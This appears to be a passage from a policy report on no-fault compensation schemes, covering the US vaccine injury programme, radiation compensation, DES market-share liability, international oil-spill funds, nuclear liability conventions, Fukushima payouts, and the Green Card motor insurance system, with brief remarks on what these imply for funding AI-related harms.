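The US Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, a no-fault fund, in 1986 because it feared that lawsuits against manufacturers would cause vaccine shortages. An injured person files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and medical reviewers at the department's Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) read the records. Justice Department lawyers then represent the government before a special master, a court officer who acts much like a judge. A tax of 75 cents on each dose pays for the program, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026).

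The programme relies on the Vaccine Injury Table, a US federal regulation that lists vaccines, injuries and the time within which the first symptom must appear (eCFR, *Vaccine injury table*, as of August 2026). If a petitioner's case matches an entry, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused the injury unless the government proves that something else more likely than not caused it.

| Vaccine | Injury | When the first symptom must appear |
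|---|---|---|
| Seasonal flu | Guillain-Barré syndrome | 3 to 42 days after vaccination |
| Seasonal flu | Shoulder injury from the injection | Within 48 hours |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | Encephalopathy or encephalitis (brain injury or inflammation) | 5 to 15 days |
| Rotavirus | Intussusception (part of the bowel slides into the next part) | 1 to 21 days |
| Tetanus | Anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) | Within 4 hours |

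Some entries have a minimum delay as well as a maximum, presumably because an immune reaction takes a few days to develop. Someone whose legs go weak the morning after a flu shot was probably already ill. Detailed definitions also exclude some cases, such as a shoulder injury when earlier trouble in the same shoulder would explain the symptoms, or a bowel obstruction that follows the third dose of rotavirus vaccine. An unexplained illness still counts if it fits the definition and begins within the time limits.

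For a few injuries, a laboratory test can show whether the vaccine was the cause. Measles vaccine contains a weakened live virus, which can make a person with a poor immune system ill. If a test identifies the vaccine strain, the Table sets no time limit. If it finds the wild virus, the Table does not cover the case. The 12-month limit applies only when nobody did the test or the result was inconclusive, so the Table relies on timing only when better evidence is lacking.

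The Table wrongly pays a person whose Guillain-Barré syndrome began three weeks after a flu shot but came from an unnoticed infection. It gives no help to a person whose vaccine-induced symptoms began on day 45, or who suffered a side effect too rare to have been studied.

People whose injuries are not on the Vaccine Injury Table can still try to prove causation themselves. Under a court decision called *Althen*, they need a medical theory connecting the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing. This is a lighter burden than in an ordinary lawsuit, which would also require proof that the manufacturer was at fault, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026). It is still much harder than showing that an injury matches the Table. For the HPV vaccine, the Table covers only anaphylaxis, shoulder injury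 and fainting, so people claiming for other illnesses have to prove causation. Among petitions filed from 2006 to 2024 and since decided, 25% of those naming the HPV vaccine succeeded, compared with 86% of those naming the flu vaccine. Some of that gap may reflect weaker claims, but the Table probably explains a good part of it.

According to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026), the programme received 30,096 petitions between 1988 and 1 August 2026. It compensated 13,310, dismissed 13,360 and paid out about $5.7 billion, including lawyers' fees. The even split understates how often recent petitions succeed, because about 4,300 of the dismissals date from fiscal years 2011 and 2012, when special masters were clearing petitions that blamed vaccines for autism. They had heard a few test cases, found no good evidence that vaccines could cause autism, and applied that finding to thousands of petitions.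 Of the petitions filed from 2006 to 2024 and since decided, 74% ended in payment.

Most of the paid cases never produced a finding on causation. Of 11,050 successful petitions in that period, the government conceded 4,010, special masters or judges decided 534 in the petitioner's favour, and the parties settled the other 6,506. Settling saves both sides time and risk, and HRSA notes that a settlement is not evidence that the vaccine caused the injury. The programme works partly by presuming causation and partly by letting the parties bargain, with each side knowing roughly what a special master would do.

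The US vaccine injury compensation programme is slower than Congress intended. A 1989 amendment directed special masters to decide within 240 days and let petitioners leave and sue if the special masters missed that deadline. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that petitions filed since 1999 had taken five and a half years on average, or three and a half without the autism cases. The average is now two to three years. The law allows only eight special masters, and they had more than 3,400 petitions pending in September 2025, about two and a half years' work at the current rate. The programme also pays petitioners' reasonable legal fees, win or lose. Legal fees and costs took $64 million of the $207 million it spent in fiscal 2025.

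Some petitioners now use the deadline to leave the programme. Hundreds of people have sued Merck over its HPV vaccine, most of them after going through the programme. The chief special master noted that one lawyer had filed and then withdrawn about 320 petitions. Claimants who expect to lose under a presumption have little reason to stay, so the protection manufacturers get from the scheme depends partly on how generous the list is.

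The health secretary can change the Table by regulation, which exposes it to political pressure. HHS added shoulder injuries in 2017, issued a rule removing them in January 2021, and later rescinded that rule. More recently, news reports have speculated that the secretary may try to add autism, although opponents could challenge this in court. A mistaken entry on the Table would affect every petition that relied on it, whereas a special master's mistake on specific causation affects only one.

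Claims over COVID-19 vaccines go to a separate programme for emergency medicines, which requires strong scientific proof and at first had no table of presumed injuries for these vaccines. By 1 June 2026 it had made 8,004 decisions and found 149 claims eligible, under 2%, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). That share is far lower than the older programme's. The standard of proof is only part of the reason, since some claimants lost because they sent no medical records.

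### From a group's risk to one person's claim

Suppose 100,000 people are exposed to a chemical and 150 of them develop an illness. In a similar unexposed group of the same size, 100 people develop it. The relative risk (RR) is the rate among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed, here 150 ÷ 100 = 1.5.

If the groups are otherwise alike, about 100 of the exposed patients would have become ill anyway, and the chemical accounts for the other 50. The probability of causation for a patient picked at random from the 150 is the extra rate divided by the total rate:

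(exposed rate − unexposed rate) ÷ exposed rate.

Dividing the top and bottom by the unexposed rate gives

probability of causation = (RR − 1) ÷ RR = 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1/3.

Suppose full compensation for the illness is $90,000 per patient. The chemical has done 50 × $90,000 = $4.5 million of harm, and nobody can tell which 50 patients it harmed.

| Rule | Payments | Total | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Nobody is paid | $0 | 50 people whom the chemical injured get nothing |
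| Presumption | All 150 get $90,000 | $13.5 million | 100 people are paid for an illness they would have had anyway |
| Proportional award | All 150 get $30,000 | $4.5 million | 50 people get $60,000 too little and 100 get $30,000 too much |

Under the more-likely-than-not rule, compensation goes from nothing to full once the relative risk exceeds 2, because the probability that the exposure caused any given case then exceeds one half. If a chemical raises the number of cases from an expected 100 to 199, it has injured 99 people, but nobody receives anything. At 201 cases, all 201 people receive full compensation, although 100 of them would have been ill anyway. A company whose product consistently raises a risk by half would never pay.

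Proportional awards avoid an all-or-nothing cutoff and make the company pay for about as much harm as it caused. A scheme that British nuclear employers and trade unions set up in 1982 does this in steps, paying a quarter of a full award once the probability of causation reaches 20%, half from 30%, three quarters from 40% and the whole sum from 50%. Under this scheme, each of the 150 patients would get half. A patient at 19% would still get nothing, but each cutoff changes the award by a quarter of the full sum, rather than all of it as under the ordinary rule.

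The formula assumes that the exposed and unexposed groups otherwise face similar risks. If the exposed people also smoked more, tobacco caused some of the 50 extra cases. The claimant also has to be typical of the exposed group, since a heavily exposed worker will usually have a higher probability than one third and a lightly exposed worker a lower one. The formula also assumes that the exposure doesn't protect some people while harming others. If the chemical prevented 20 of the 100 expected cases, it must have caused 70 of the 150, which is 47%.

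Even when all of this holds, the formula can understate causation, as the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have argued since the late 1980s. It counts the extra cases but misses people who would have fallen ill anyway, but later. Suppose 40 of the 100 expected patients would have become ill at 70, but the chemical made them ill at 55. A study that follows everyone into old age still finds 150 cases against 100, so RR remains 1.5 and the formula gives one third. Yet the chemical harmed 90 of the 150, or 60%, so a fund with a more-likely-than-not rule ought to pay all 150, though the 40 who lost 15 years of health might deserve a smaller award.

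The totals can't show how many of the 100 are in this position, which could be none or all of them. One third is therefore a minimum, and a court that treats it as the actual probability favours the defendant. Some American courts have done something close to this by requiring a relative risk above 2.

### Nuclear weapons workers

The American programme for nuclear weapons workers uses the same formula but strongly favours the claimant. Congress set it up in 2000 for employees of the Department of Energy, its predecessors and their contractors. A worker with cancer qualifies if radiation on the job was "at least as likely as not" to have caused it, a probability of 50% or more. The eCFR's *Guidelines for Determining Probability of Causation* (2002) define that probability as the cancer risk from the radiation divided by the sum of that risk and the baseline risk, which equals (RR − 1) ÷ RR.

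NIOSH, a federal health institute, first estimates the worker's radiation dose for each year. The Department of Labor enters these doses into a computer program, along with the type of cancer, the worker's sex, year of birth and date of diagnosis, and, for lung cancer, smoking history. The program's risk models come mostly from studies of Japanese atomic bomb survivors. If doctors know where a cancer spread but not where it started, the department runs the calculation for each likely starting point and uses the highest result. It ran 5,850 such calculations between April and June 2026 (Department of Labor, 2026).

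Every input is uncertain. Dose records may be incomplete, different kinds of radiation do different amounts of damage, and risks among Japanese survivors of a single blast may not carry over to Americans exposed a little at a time. The program therefore produces a range of possible probabilities, and the law requires the department to use the upper 99% credibility limit, the value that the true probability has only a 1% chance of exceeding. In effect, the department refuses a claim only if it is at least 99% sure that the probability of causation is below one half.

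For example, the best estimate of a worker's relative risk might be 1.2, which gives a probability of causation of one in six. If the upper limit for relative risk is 2.0, the probability at that limit is 50% and the department pays. If the best estimate is right, five out of six workers in the same position will have received money for cancers that radiation did not cause.

Strangely, using the upper limit means that claimants do better when there is less data. In the earlier example, with 150 cases where 100 were expected, the upper 99% limit for RR is about 1.8 if the only uncertainty is chance variation in the number of cases. The probability at that limit is about 45%, so nobody would be paid. A study one tenth the size might find 15 cases where 10 were expected. RR would still be 1.5 and the best estimate of the probability would still be one third, but the upper limit for RR would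 be about 2.7. The probability at that limit is about 63%, so everybody would be paid.

This effect has determined whether a whole disease was covered. The programme originally excluded chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer with only limited evidence of a link to radiation. When HHS (2012) added it, the programme's scientific advisory board agreed, citing the legal requirement to use the 99% limit. All seven parties that commented supported the proposal.

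It seems fair for such a generous rule to place the doubt on the government and its contractors, because they exposed the workers, measured the doses and kept the records. The rule still wrongly excludes some people. Radiation probably causes a few cancers even among workers with small, well-measured doses, and those workers can't reach 50% at any credible limit.

When NIOSH cannot estimate a group of workers' doses well enough, the health secretary can add them to a Special Exposure Cohort. The programme then presumes that work caused a member's cancer if the member worked at the listed place for long enough and has one of about 22 listed cancers. In the early 2020s, roughly 70% of the programme's cancer awards went through this cohort, so its causation model, the most elaborate in any compensation scheme, decided only a minority of successful cancer claims.

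### People who lived near the tests

Under a 1990 law, people who lived downwind of America's above-ground nuclear tests ("downwinders") can receive compensation without an estimate of their radiation dose. They qualify by place, period and disease. They generally need to have spent at least a year in a listed area between January 1951 and November 1962 and then developed a listed cancer. For New Mexico, the period starts in September 1944 to include the first atomic test. The cancer must have appeared at least five years after the first exposure, or two years for leukaemia. The payment is $100,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026).

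A woman who lived in Salt Lake City throughout 1955 and developed breast cancer in 1985 would qualify even if her mother and both her sisters had the disease too, but someone who spent only ten months of 1955 there would not, however heavy the fallout was where they lived. The weapons workers' programme would have tried to estimate each person's radiation dose. For downwinders, this would mean reconstructing weather, diet and milk supplies from seventy years ago for tens of thousands of people, and the results would be very rough.

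Not having to prove causation in each case saves considerable effort. A complete application is approved automatically if the Justice Department has not decided it within 12 months. By 27 March 2026, the department had approved 27,311 and denied 5,311 of the downwinder claims received under the earlier rules, according to its *Awards to Date 03/27/2026* (2026). Under the wider rules that Congress passed in July 2025, it had approved 1,080 and denied none, with 6,482 pending, but the easiest claims may well have come first.

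This simplicity leads to many mistaken payments. Cancers of the breast, colon and lung are common everywhere, and the scheme now covers anyone with a listed cancer who was in Utah, Idaho or New Mexico for long enough. Most of the people it pays would probably have developed cancer without the bomb tests. The scheme also wrongly refuses people who fall just outside its limits on place or illness. Lifelong residents of Idaho got nothing before 2025, and residents of neighbouring Montana still get nothing. Downwinders with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia are also excluded, though a weapons worker with the same illness can claim.

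Geographic eligibility rules also attract lobbying in a way that dose calculations do not. The 2025 law added people who had lived for two years in certain postal districts of Alaska, Kentucky, Missouri and Tennessee, near sites linked to the wartime bomb project and its waste. More than 23,000 of them had filed claims by late August 2026. The money comes from general taxation, so neither the claimants nor the officials who approve claims have much reason to object to a long list of eligible districts. If a few companies paid for the fund, they would resist such a list more strongly.

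### When the maker is unknown

Sometimes it is clear that a product caused an injury, but not who made it. From the 1940s to 1971, American doctors gave pregnant women the drug DES to prevent miscarriage. Some of their daughters later developed a rare cancer, clear-cell adenocarcinoma, at about 40 times the usual rate. The formula gives 39 ÷ 40, or 97.5%, so few people disputed that DES was responsible. But about 200 companies had made the same drug, and by the time the daughters fell ill, pharmacists had thrown away the prescriptions and the mothers could not remember the brand.

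In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California created market-share liability for a daughter who could not identify which company had made the drug that her mother took and that harmed her. She could sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each company then owed a share of her damages equal to its share of the market, unless it could prove that it had not made the tablets her mother took.

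Suppose that three surviving companies had 50%, 30% and 10% of the market, and that the firms with the last 10% have closed. A daughter with a $1 million loss receives $900,000, because nobody pays the closed firms' share. The company with half the market pays $500,000, although it caused either her entire injury or none of it. Over 1,000 similar claims, however, it will have caused about 500 of the injuries and will pay half of every loss, so its total payments will roughly match the harm it caused. In any single case, companies pay for an injury that another company's product caused, but these errors between companies largely cancel out if there are many claims and the sales figures are reliable.

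Market-share liability depends on the products being equally dangerous. DES tablets from different makers were interchangeable, so sales were a fair measure of harm, but AI models from different developers mostly are not interchangeable. If one company's product is twice as risky as its rival's, dividing liability by market share undercharges the careless firm and overcharges the careful one. Several American states rejected market-share liability altogether. Daughters of women who took DES lost their cases there, even when the drug had plainly caused their injuries, because they could not name a manufacturer.

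Courts that hold manufacturers liable without proof of whose product caused the harm disagree about who should bear the remaining errors. In 1989, New York's highest court decided to use national market shares and to charge a company even if it could prove that a particular mother had never taken its DES tablets, reasoning that it had still put the public at risk. In California, victims cannot recover the share of firms that have closed. The Dutch Supreme Court put that loss on the surviving companies in 1992, when it allowed a woman exposed to DES before birth to claim full compensation from any one manufacturer unless it could show that its product was not the cause. That company could then try to recover the others' shares.

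## Who pays when an oil spill or nuclear accident crosses a border?

In the DES cases, judges had to decide who should pay decades after the harm. Treaties on oil spills and nuclear accidents settle this in advance through channelling, which directs all claims to one party, the tanker's owner or the nuclear plant's operator, even if others contributed to the accident. Victims know whom to claim against before anyone has investigated, and that party knows how much insurance to buy. Since one company's insurance may fall far short of the damage, both systems also use layered cover, in which each source of money pays only after the previous one has run out.

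### The tanker owner and the two oil funds

Three treaties govern spills of crude and other heavy oils from tankers (texts in IOPC Funds, *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage*, 2025). The 1992 Civil Liability Convention makes a ship's registered owner strictly liable for pollution damage in a member state. Victims cannot sue the crew, pilot, charterer, manager or salvors unless they intended the damage or acted recklessly, knowing that it would probably result.

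In return, the owner gets a limit on liability that depends on the size of the ship. The treaties express it in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), a unit that the International Monetary Fund bases on several major currencies and that was worth about £1.02 in December 2025. The limit is SDR 4.51 million for a tanker of up to 5,000 tons, plus SDR 631 for each further ton, up to a maximum of SDR 89.77 million. For a 10,000-ton tanker it is

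4,510,000 + (5,000 × 631) = SDR 7,665,000.

An owner who caused the damage intentionally or recklessly loses the limit on liability. Any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil must have insurance up to its limit, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. Member states must enforce the insurance requirement for every such tanker that uses their ports, even if it flies the flag of a country outside the treaty.

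The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), an intergovernmental organisation in London with a director and 26 staff, run the other two layers. The 1992 Fund pays when the owner is not liable, cannot pay, or has reached the limit. The Supplementary Fund adds money in countries that have also chosen to join it.

| Layer | Who pays | Total available for one spill, including earlier layers |
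|---|---|---|
| Shipowner | The owner's insurer | SDR 4.51 million to 89.77 million (£4.6 million to £92 million) |
| 1992 Fund | Companies that receive oil by sea in 123 member states | SDR 203 million (£208 million) |
| Supplementary Fund | Companies that receive oil by sea in 34 of those states, or the states themselves for small quantities | SDR 750 million (£767 million) |

The 1992 Fund's limit rises to SDR 300.74 million if any three members together receive at least 600 million tons of oil in a year. India, Japan and South Korea, the three largest recipients, received about 528 million in 2024.

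The shipowner and the 1992 Fund have different exemptions. The owner pays nothing if it proves that the damage resulted from war or from a natural phenomenon "of an exceptional, inevitable and irresistible character". It is also exempt if it proves that a third party caused all of the damage on purpose, or that the damage was entirely due to a public authority's negligence in maintaining lights or other navigational aids. Of these four exemptions, only war also applies to the Fund. If a tsunami wrecks a tanker, for example, the owner owes nothing, but the Fund pays up to its usual limit. The Fund also owes nothing for oil from a warship, or if the claimant cannot prove that the damage came from an incident involving a ship, though the claimant does not have to prove which ship.

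The treaties also remove most of the obstacles the patient in Hamburg would face. Victims sue in the country where the pollution caused damage, and courts in the other member states must enforce the judgment without reopening the merits. Most claimants never need to go to court, because the Fund and the ship's insurer usually open a joint claims office nearby. After the small tanker Princess Empress sank in the Philippines in 2023, the office registered 40,842 claims, mostly from the fishing industry. By the end of 2025, 36,873 of them had received a payment, according to IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The 1992 Fund had paid 2.4 billion pesos (about £30 million), several times the owner's limit of £4.6 million, which was based on the ship's size.

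The Gulfstream spill was a harder case because the barge had no insurer and no known flag, and investigators still have not established who owned it. The barge capsized off Tobago in February 2024 and spilled an estimated 4,652 tonnes of fuel oil, some of which reached the Dutch island of Bonaire. Angola detained the tug that had been towing it, for straying into oil field exclusion zones, but the tug escaped. Under fault liability, the victims would have had nobody to sue. By the end of 2025, the 1992 Fund had nonetheless received 357 claims for $48.5 million, assessed 236 of them and paid about 44 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars (roughly $6.5 million).

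### A levy on oil

The money for those victims came from oil companies in other countries. Any company or public body that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude and heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in a calendar year must contribute to the 1992 Fund. Trinidad and Tobago was one of 38 member states that received no such oil in 2024, so nobody there contributed for that year's oil.

Governments report each company's receipts, and the Fund's assembly, in which every member state has a seat, decides how much money it needs. The charge per tonne is that sum divided by all the oil that contributors received. For example, the assembly decided in November 2025 to raise £15 million for a spill in Singapore from the tanker Marine Honour. Contributors had received 1,440,562,215 tonnes in the relevant year, so the levy was

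£15,000,000 ÷ 1,440,562,215 = £0.0104 a tonne,

or about a penny. The assembly raised £34.5 million in all that month, for three spills and general expenses, as IOPC Funds (2025) explain. A refinery that had received 10 million tonnes in each of the relevant years would owe about £236,000. Even the £75 million levy due in 2004 for the Prestige, a tanker that sank off Spain, came to only 5.5 pence a tonne.

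The Fund raises most of this money after a spill. A general fund covers the first SDR 4 million of each incident, and the assembly sets up a separate account for each large incident. Companies pay into that account according to the oil they received in the year before the spill, so they cannot reduce their bills by importing less afterwards. The Fund returns whatever is left over. It collected £118 million for the Erika, which sank off France in 1999, and gave back £51.2 million.

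A levy like this depends on honest reporting by governments that gain little from it. At the end of 2025, 30 member states had overdue oil reports, and the Dominican Republic had not completed its reports for any year since 1999. The Fund can now bill companies based on estimates. It also withholds compensation from a state's public authorities, but not from private victims, if the state's reports or its companies' payments are two years overdue. This rule applied to sixteen states, including Russia, where two tankers spilled oil in 2024. Still, companies had paid 98% of contributions.

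A newer problem is that many ships carrying Russian oil in defiance of sanctions have doubtful insurance. If one spills its cargo, the 1992 Fund may have to pay the shipowner's share as well as its own. Delegations raised this risk in November 2025, according to Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* (2025). If the Fund did pay, law-abiding oil importers would be covering spills by shipowners who had saved money by ignoring the rules.

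### The Hebei Spirit: too many claims for the money

On 7 December 2007, a crane barge operated by Samsung Heavy Industries struck the tanker Hebei Spirit, anchored off the west coast of South Korea. About 10,900 tonnes of crude oil escaped, and 127,483 claims followed. The figures below come from IOPC Funds (2019).

| Hebei Spirit | Billion won |
|---|---|
| Amount claimed | 4,227 |
| Amount the trial court allowed in 2013 | 738 |
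| Amount finally allowed, after objections and appeals | 432.9 |
| Maximum available from the shipowner and the 1992 Fund | 321.6 |

When valid claims exceed the limit, the treaty requires that everyone receive the same percentage of their loss. Here that percentage was 321.6 ÷ 432.9, or about 74%, but nobody could have calculated it in the spring of 2008, when people needed the money. If the Fund had paid the first claimants in full, it might have had too little left for the rest, and the UNCC's experience suggests that it would have recovered very little of any overpayment.

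In June 2008 the Fund's executive committee set payments at 35% of each assessed loss because the total was uncertain (IOPC Funds, 2014). At that rate the money would have covered valid claims of about 919 billion won, more than twice the final figure. On the trial court's figure of 738 billion won, the right rate would have been only 44%, so 35% was less overcautious than it looks now. The rate had reached 60% by October 2017, and the Fund paid over the last of the money for victims in April 2019, more than eleven years after the spill.

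Korean fishermen did not have to wait that long, because a special law of 2008 authorised the government to pay every assessed claim in full and then collect from the insurer and the Fund in their place. The state covered the shortfall of about 111 billion won. Korea has since joined the Supplementary Fund, whose limit would have been worth about 1,190 billion won at the exchange rate used for this spill, enough to pay every valid claim.

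The Prestige spill of 2002 left a much larger gap. The older limit of SDR 135 million still applied, which made €171.5 million available, and in May 2003 the Fund limited payments to 15% (IOPC Funds, 2018). Spain's Supreme Court eventually awarded €1,439 million, part of it for moral and purely environmental damage that the Fund does not cover. Spanish claimants' share of the rest came to 15.22%, almost exactly the level the Fund had set, according to Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds* (2023). Spain, like Korea, used public money to compensate victims in full. In both spills, taxpayers bore most of the cost of proportional reduction because a fairly rich government stepped in. Fishermen in a poorer country might have received only the 15%.

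### Nuclear operators, their governments and their neighbours

Most western European countries with nuclear power belong to the Paris Convention of 1960, which makes the operator of a nuclear plant strictly liable for an accident and forbids claims against anyone else. The operator must have insurance or other financial security. The related Brussels Convention adds public money to the compensation. In 2004, governments agreed to raise the amounts under both conventions, and the increases took effect on 1 January 2022.

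| Layer | Who pays | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Insurance or other security | €700 million | €700 million |
| Country where the plant is | Public funds | €500 million | €1.2 billion |
| All Brussels Convention members together | Public funds | €300 million | €1.5 billion |

The €700 million is a minimum, and some countries, such as Germany, set no upper limit on the operator's liability. The old minimum was SDR 5 million (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2021). Members share the cost of the joint layer by a formula weighted 35% by the size of their economies and 65% by the thermal power of their reactors. A country with many reactors therefore contributes more even if the accident happens elsewhere.

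Limited insurance was probably one reason the new amounts took almost 18 years to come into force. The pool that insures British nuclear plants could cover only about €200 million in 2004, compared with €1.2 billion by 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear insurers provide 'certainty' to support decarbonisation* (2021). If a government requires more insurance than insurers will sell, either the activity stops or the state has to provide the cover itself.

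Under Article 9 of the revised Paris Convention, the operator is exempt from liability only if the accident was directly due to armed conflict, hostilities, civil war or insurrection. The original text also exempted operators for accidents due to a grave and exceptional natural disaster, unless national law provided otherwise, but the 2004 revision removed that exemption. A European nuclear operator therefore has to pay for an accident caused by an earthquake, whereas a tanker owner might not.

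The two systems also differ on where victims claim. If a French reactor contaminated a farm near Freiburg, the German farmer would have to claim in France, because only the courts of the country where the accident happened have jurisdiction. The revised convention also requires that country to give all claims from one accident to a single court. This makes sense when the money is limited, since one court can apply one law and divide the sum consistently. But the farmer has to deal with a foreign court in a foreign language, whereas a German victim of an oil spill could claim at home.

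### Price-Anderson: every reactor owner pays

The United States has its own system under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each nuclear site has $500 million of private insurance for harm to the public. If an accident costs more, the owner of every commercial power reactor in the country must contribute, wherever the accident happened and however well that owner runs its own plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the total at more than $16 billion.

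That works out at a little over $160 million for each of the about 95 reactors in the system. Owners pay in annual instalments of roughly $25 million per reactor, so collecting the full amount would take six or seven years. If damages exceeded the total, Congress would have to decide what to do.

This arrangement provides about ten times as much money as the European layers, and it costs the reactor owners almost nothing until there is an accident. Its weakness is that all the owners have to pay at the same time. A serious accident might also lead regulators to shut down similar reactors, just when their owners needed the income. Each reactor that closes also reduces the pool by $160 million.

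### Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Japanese law put unlimited, strict liability on the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), but required it to have cover of only ¥120 billion for each site. Ordinary insurance excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, so an indemnity contract with the government covered them instead. The law exempted operators from liability for grave natural disasters of an exceptional character, but the government did not accept that the exemption applied, even though the earthquake was the strongest ever recorded in Japan.

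TEPCO received ¥188.9 billion under its indemnity contracts, including a smaller payment for a neighbouring plant. By 25 April 2025 it had paid ¥11,553 billion in compensation, according to its *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025). In a later notice, TEPCO (2026) expected the total to pass about ¥11,741 billion by the end of September 2026. The expected total is very roughly $75 billion, or 62 times what the indemnity provided.

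Claims by businesses and other organisations, which seem to include the cost of decontamination, made up about ¥7.4 trillion of the amount paid by April 2025. Individuals received ¥3.5 trillion in 1.13 million cases, or about ¥3.1 million per case. A separate group, people claiming for voluntary evacuation, received ¥447 billion in almost 2 million cases, or about ¥225,000 per case.

TEPCO could not have paid these sums and stayed in business. A few months after the accident, parliament created a public corporation, now called the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation (NDF). The government gives the NDF special bonds, which the NDF cashes as needed to give TEPCO grants. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators pay annual contributions to the NDF, which uses them to repay the government over several decades. In the summer of 2026 TEPCO was applying for its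 172nd instalment. The resulting scheme resembles Price-Anderson, except that the other operators learned of their obligation only after the accident, and the state advanced the money so that victims did not have to wait for it.

TEPCO still faces lawsuits from people who consider its payments too low. On 2 September 2026, a court in Osaka ordered it to pay about ¥90 million in total to 103 of 221 plaintiffs (Jiji Press, *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations*, 2026). The court held TEPCO responsible regardless of negligence but cleared the state, following a 2022 Supreme Court decision. Because of strict liability, the evacuees did not have to argue over whether TEPCO should have built a higher sea wall, but they were still disputing the size of their losses fifteen years after the accident.

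### What made a levy possible

Oil suits a levy for three reasons. Ports and terminals already measure the tonnes they receive, and a shipload of crude is hard to hide. Probably only several hundred companies worldwide pay, because the 150,000-tonne threshold leaves out small importers. And the Funds have handled more than 150 incidents and paid £823 million in compensation since 1978, so contributors can see that the bills are usually small.

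The amount of oil a company receives is still a crude measure of risk. A refinery that hires only modern, well-run tankers pays the same rate as one that hires the cheapest it can find. The levy spreads the cost of spills across the industry without adjusting for the danger each company creates, and this simplicity leaves little to argue about. Even so, the Supplementary Fund's founders made an exception for Japan, which received almost a third of the oil in the fund's early years. The treaty temporarily capped Japanese companies' share of the levy at 20%, and companies elsewhere paid the difference.

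Nuclear power has an obvious unit to charge, the reactor, and few owners, but serious accidents are so rare that past losses are a poor guide to the next one. Price-Anderson therefore collects the large sums after an accident, so nobody has to predict them. The American vaccine programme taxes every dose in advance, which works because injuries are frequent enough to forecast. AI developers have no long record of compensated losses, which favours collecting after the event. But that works only if the companies still exist and governments can make them pay. Unlike a reactor or refinery, an AI company might move abroad when payment is due.

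### Should negligent suppliers escape?

Channelling can let the party most at fault pay little or nothing. In 2014 about 4,000 people sued General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had supplied the Fukushima reactors, alleging that the design was unsafe. A Tokyo court dismissed the case in 2016 because Japanese law makes only the operator liable, so the plaintiffs never had a chance to prove their allegation. The Paris Convention protects suppliers in much the same way. It lets the operator recover money only from a supplier whose contract with the operator allows it, or from an individual who caused the damage on purpose.

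Defenders of channelling reply that victims are better off with one defendant who must pay than with ten who blame each other. They add that if the operator, the reactor's designer and the maker of a valve could each owe the full cost of an accident, all three would have to insure against the same event. Insurers can put only so much money at risk on one plant, so splitting it among three policies would leave less for each.

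Suppliers may also refuse to sell if they can be held liable. India's 2010 nuclear liability law, passed with the 1984 Bhopal gas disaster in mind, allowed operators to recover money from suppliers of defective equipment. American reactor makers stayed out of the Indian market, and in December 2025 India's parliament replaced the law and removed that right.

These are good reasons not to make victims sue suppliers, but weaker reasons to stop an operator or a fund from later recovering money from a careless supplier, particularly if the supplier's liability had a limit that it could insure. The oil treaties preserve this right of recovery, but it has produced very little money. After the Prestige sank, Spain sued the American Bureau of Shipping, which had certified the ship as fit to sail, and lost in the US Court of Appeals (IOPC Funds, 2016). The 1992 Fund sued the same body in France in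 2012. A court in Bordeaux ruled that the Fund had sued too late, and by November 2025, 23 years after the spill, the Fund had appealed (IOPC Funds, 2025).

Channelling did not protect Samsung Heavy Industries after the Hebei Spirit spill, because the oil treaty does not cover the operator of another vessel that hits the tanker. But general maritime law let Samsung limit its liability according to the size of its own vessels, and a Korean court set the limit at 5.6 billion won (£3.8 million). The Korea Times (2013) complained that this was all the company "which started all this" had to contribute. Samsung later agreed, under political pressure but without a court order, to give 360 billion won to the affected communities. The 1992 Fund claimed the 134.8 billion won it had paid to the Korean government, but it had to share the 5.6 billion with Samsung's other claimants. For a fund to recover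 a useful amount from careless suppliers, their liability limits have to reflect the harm they can cause, not the value or size of what they supplied.

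## How can victims claim at home when the cause is abroad or unknown?

Since 1953, the Green Card system has let people in much of Europe claim at home for accidents caused there by visiting foreign drivers. If a French lorry wrecks a German farmer's tractor near Freiburg, he can claim in Germany, under German law, from a German organisation that later recovers the money from France. But if a French reactor contaminates his fields, he must claim in France. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) and its partners set up a fund so that people in 92 lower-income countries could seek compensation for vaccine injuries without suing foreign manufacturers. By May 2024 it had approved 16 claims.

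### A Polish van in Hamburg

The Green Card is a certificate of motor insurance that other countries accept. Each participating country has a bureau, an association of the motor insurers that do business there. As Blees (2022) explained in a presentation for the European Law Institute, a bureau settles claims in its own country against visiting motorists. It also guarantees repayment to other bureaux when its own country's motorists cause accidents abroad. The rules between bureaux bind 46 of them, according to *Internal Regulations*, a guide from the Swiss bureau, NBI-NGF.

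Suppose a Polish delivery van knocks a cyclist down in Hamburg. A witness writes down the number plate, and the cyclist contacts the German bureau, which asks the Polish bureau who insured the van. The German bureau then handles the claim itself or passes it to the Polish insurer's agent in Germany. Either way, the Council of Bureaux's *Internal Regulations* (2025) entitle him to compensation under the law of the country where the accident happened. Here that is German law, which makes the keeper of a vehicle strictly liable for injuries. If he thinks the offer is too low, he can sue the German bureau in a German court.

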